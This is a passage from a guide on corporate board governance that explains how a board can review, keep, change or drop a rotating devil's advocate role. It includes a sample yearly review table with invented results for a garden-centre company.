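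A devil's advocate may raise only ritual objections because she has something to lose. In the Chinese data, 44.6% of directors who dissented were reappointed, compared with 55.6% of those who didn't dissent on the same votes. First-term directors dissented less than second-term colleagues voting on the same proposal. A devil's advocate is better protected because the chair gave her the job, but the reviewer should still check whether newer directors submit milder objections than longer-serving ones.

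The secretary can easily detect repeated questions by removing the names and numbers from a list of objections and asking a director which proposal the list came from. A question about whether customers who buy plants online will stay fits only one of this year's decisions, but "Has management considered the risks of integration?" could be asked about any takeover. Shared software makes repeated questions more likely.

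The most serious warning sign is that the other directors go quiet, because assigned objections may be replacing sincere dissent. Rich Fields warned in Corporate Board Member that heavy use of the role can become a crutch. The secretary can compare the number of doubts that directors write down before opening the devil's advocate's objections with the number from a year earlier. If the number has fallen, the chair should phone two or three directors and ask why.

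A board can also start to treat the challenge as its reason for the decision. A later paper might say that the purchase "survived a full devil's advocate process", as if that answered the question about online customers. The reviewer can cross out every sentence that mentions the challenge and check whether the rest still explains why the board approved the purchase.

### A one-page yearly review

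The reviewer should rely on these records more than on how directors rate the process. In June 2026 The Asia Business Daily reported that the boards of four large Korean financial groups had approved every agenda item, while their outside directors received "A grades". Low ratings can also mislead, since the most accurate groups in the reoffending experiment thought they had done worst.

G, the only director on the garden-centre rota who didn't hold the role during the year, could write the review with the company secretary. With invented results, the page might look like this:

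| Measure | Result for six decisions |
| --- | --- |
| Decisions the challenge changed | Four: a lower price for the rival, a trial of four refits, a break clause in the warehouse lease, and a delay in selling six sites |
| How those changes look now | Two right, one wrong (the delayed sites sold for £200,000 less), one too early to judge |
| Changes based on a point no other director had written down | Two of four |
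| Objections written as failure conditions | 11 of 24 |
| Failure conditions checked on time | Four of the five due |
| Average Brier score, before and after the challenge | 0.24 and 0.21, on nine forecasts |
| Doubts written by other directors | 18 in the first three decisions, seven in the last three |
| Time and money | 150 directors' hours, 180 management hours, £30,000 for outside help |
| Recommendation | Keep the role, and find out why directors are writing fewer doubts |

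Nine forecasts are far too few for the better Brier score to mean much. The drop from 18 doubts to seven deserves more attention. It might just reflect three simpler decisions, so G should read the doubts before recommending a remedy. If the other directors have begun to leave objections to the devil's advocate, the chair could hold back the advocate's objections until everyone else has submitted their doubts.

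None of these numbers should become a target. A holder who knows that the board counts failure conditions can easily write five trivial ones.

### Keeping, changing or dropping the role

The board should agree on the grounds for its decision before it sees the results. No research sets the right thresholds, but these would be reasonable:

- Keep the role if, in the past two years, it brought out at least one important point that nobody else had written down and that changed a proposal, added a condition or led to a test.
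- Change it if it brings out such points but the records show a fault the board can fix, such as late documents, unchecked failure conditions or a chief executive who influences the rota.
- Drop it if two years and at least twelve decisions produce no such point, if the other directors stay silent after the chair has tried to fix that, or if its objections have repeatedly stopped proposals that later proved sound.

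One year without an important point isn't enough reason to drop the role. If the role brings out an important point in one decision out of five on average, the chance that it brings out none is about 26% over six decisions and about 7% over twelve.

Before dropping the role for lack of results, the chair should ask management what it changed or withdrew because it expected a challenge. Executives may exaggerate, so the chair should also ask to see earlier drafts. If the finance team now tests every forecast on unfamiliar cases before it writes a paper, the devil's advocate may have little left to find because the role is working.

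A board might also stop using the role because the directors have begun to disagree openly without it. This would show if, decision after decision, the other directors had already written down nearly everything the devil's advocate raised. The chair could then take the next two large decisions without a devil's advocate and keep collecting written doubts. If the directors then raise few or none, the rota can start again with whoever is due.
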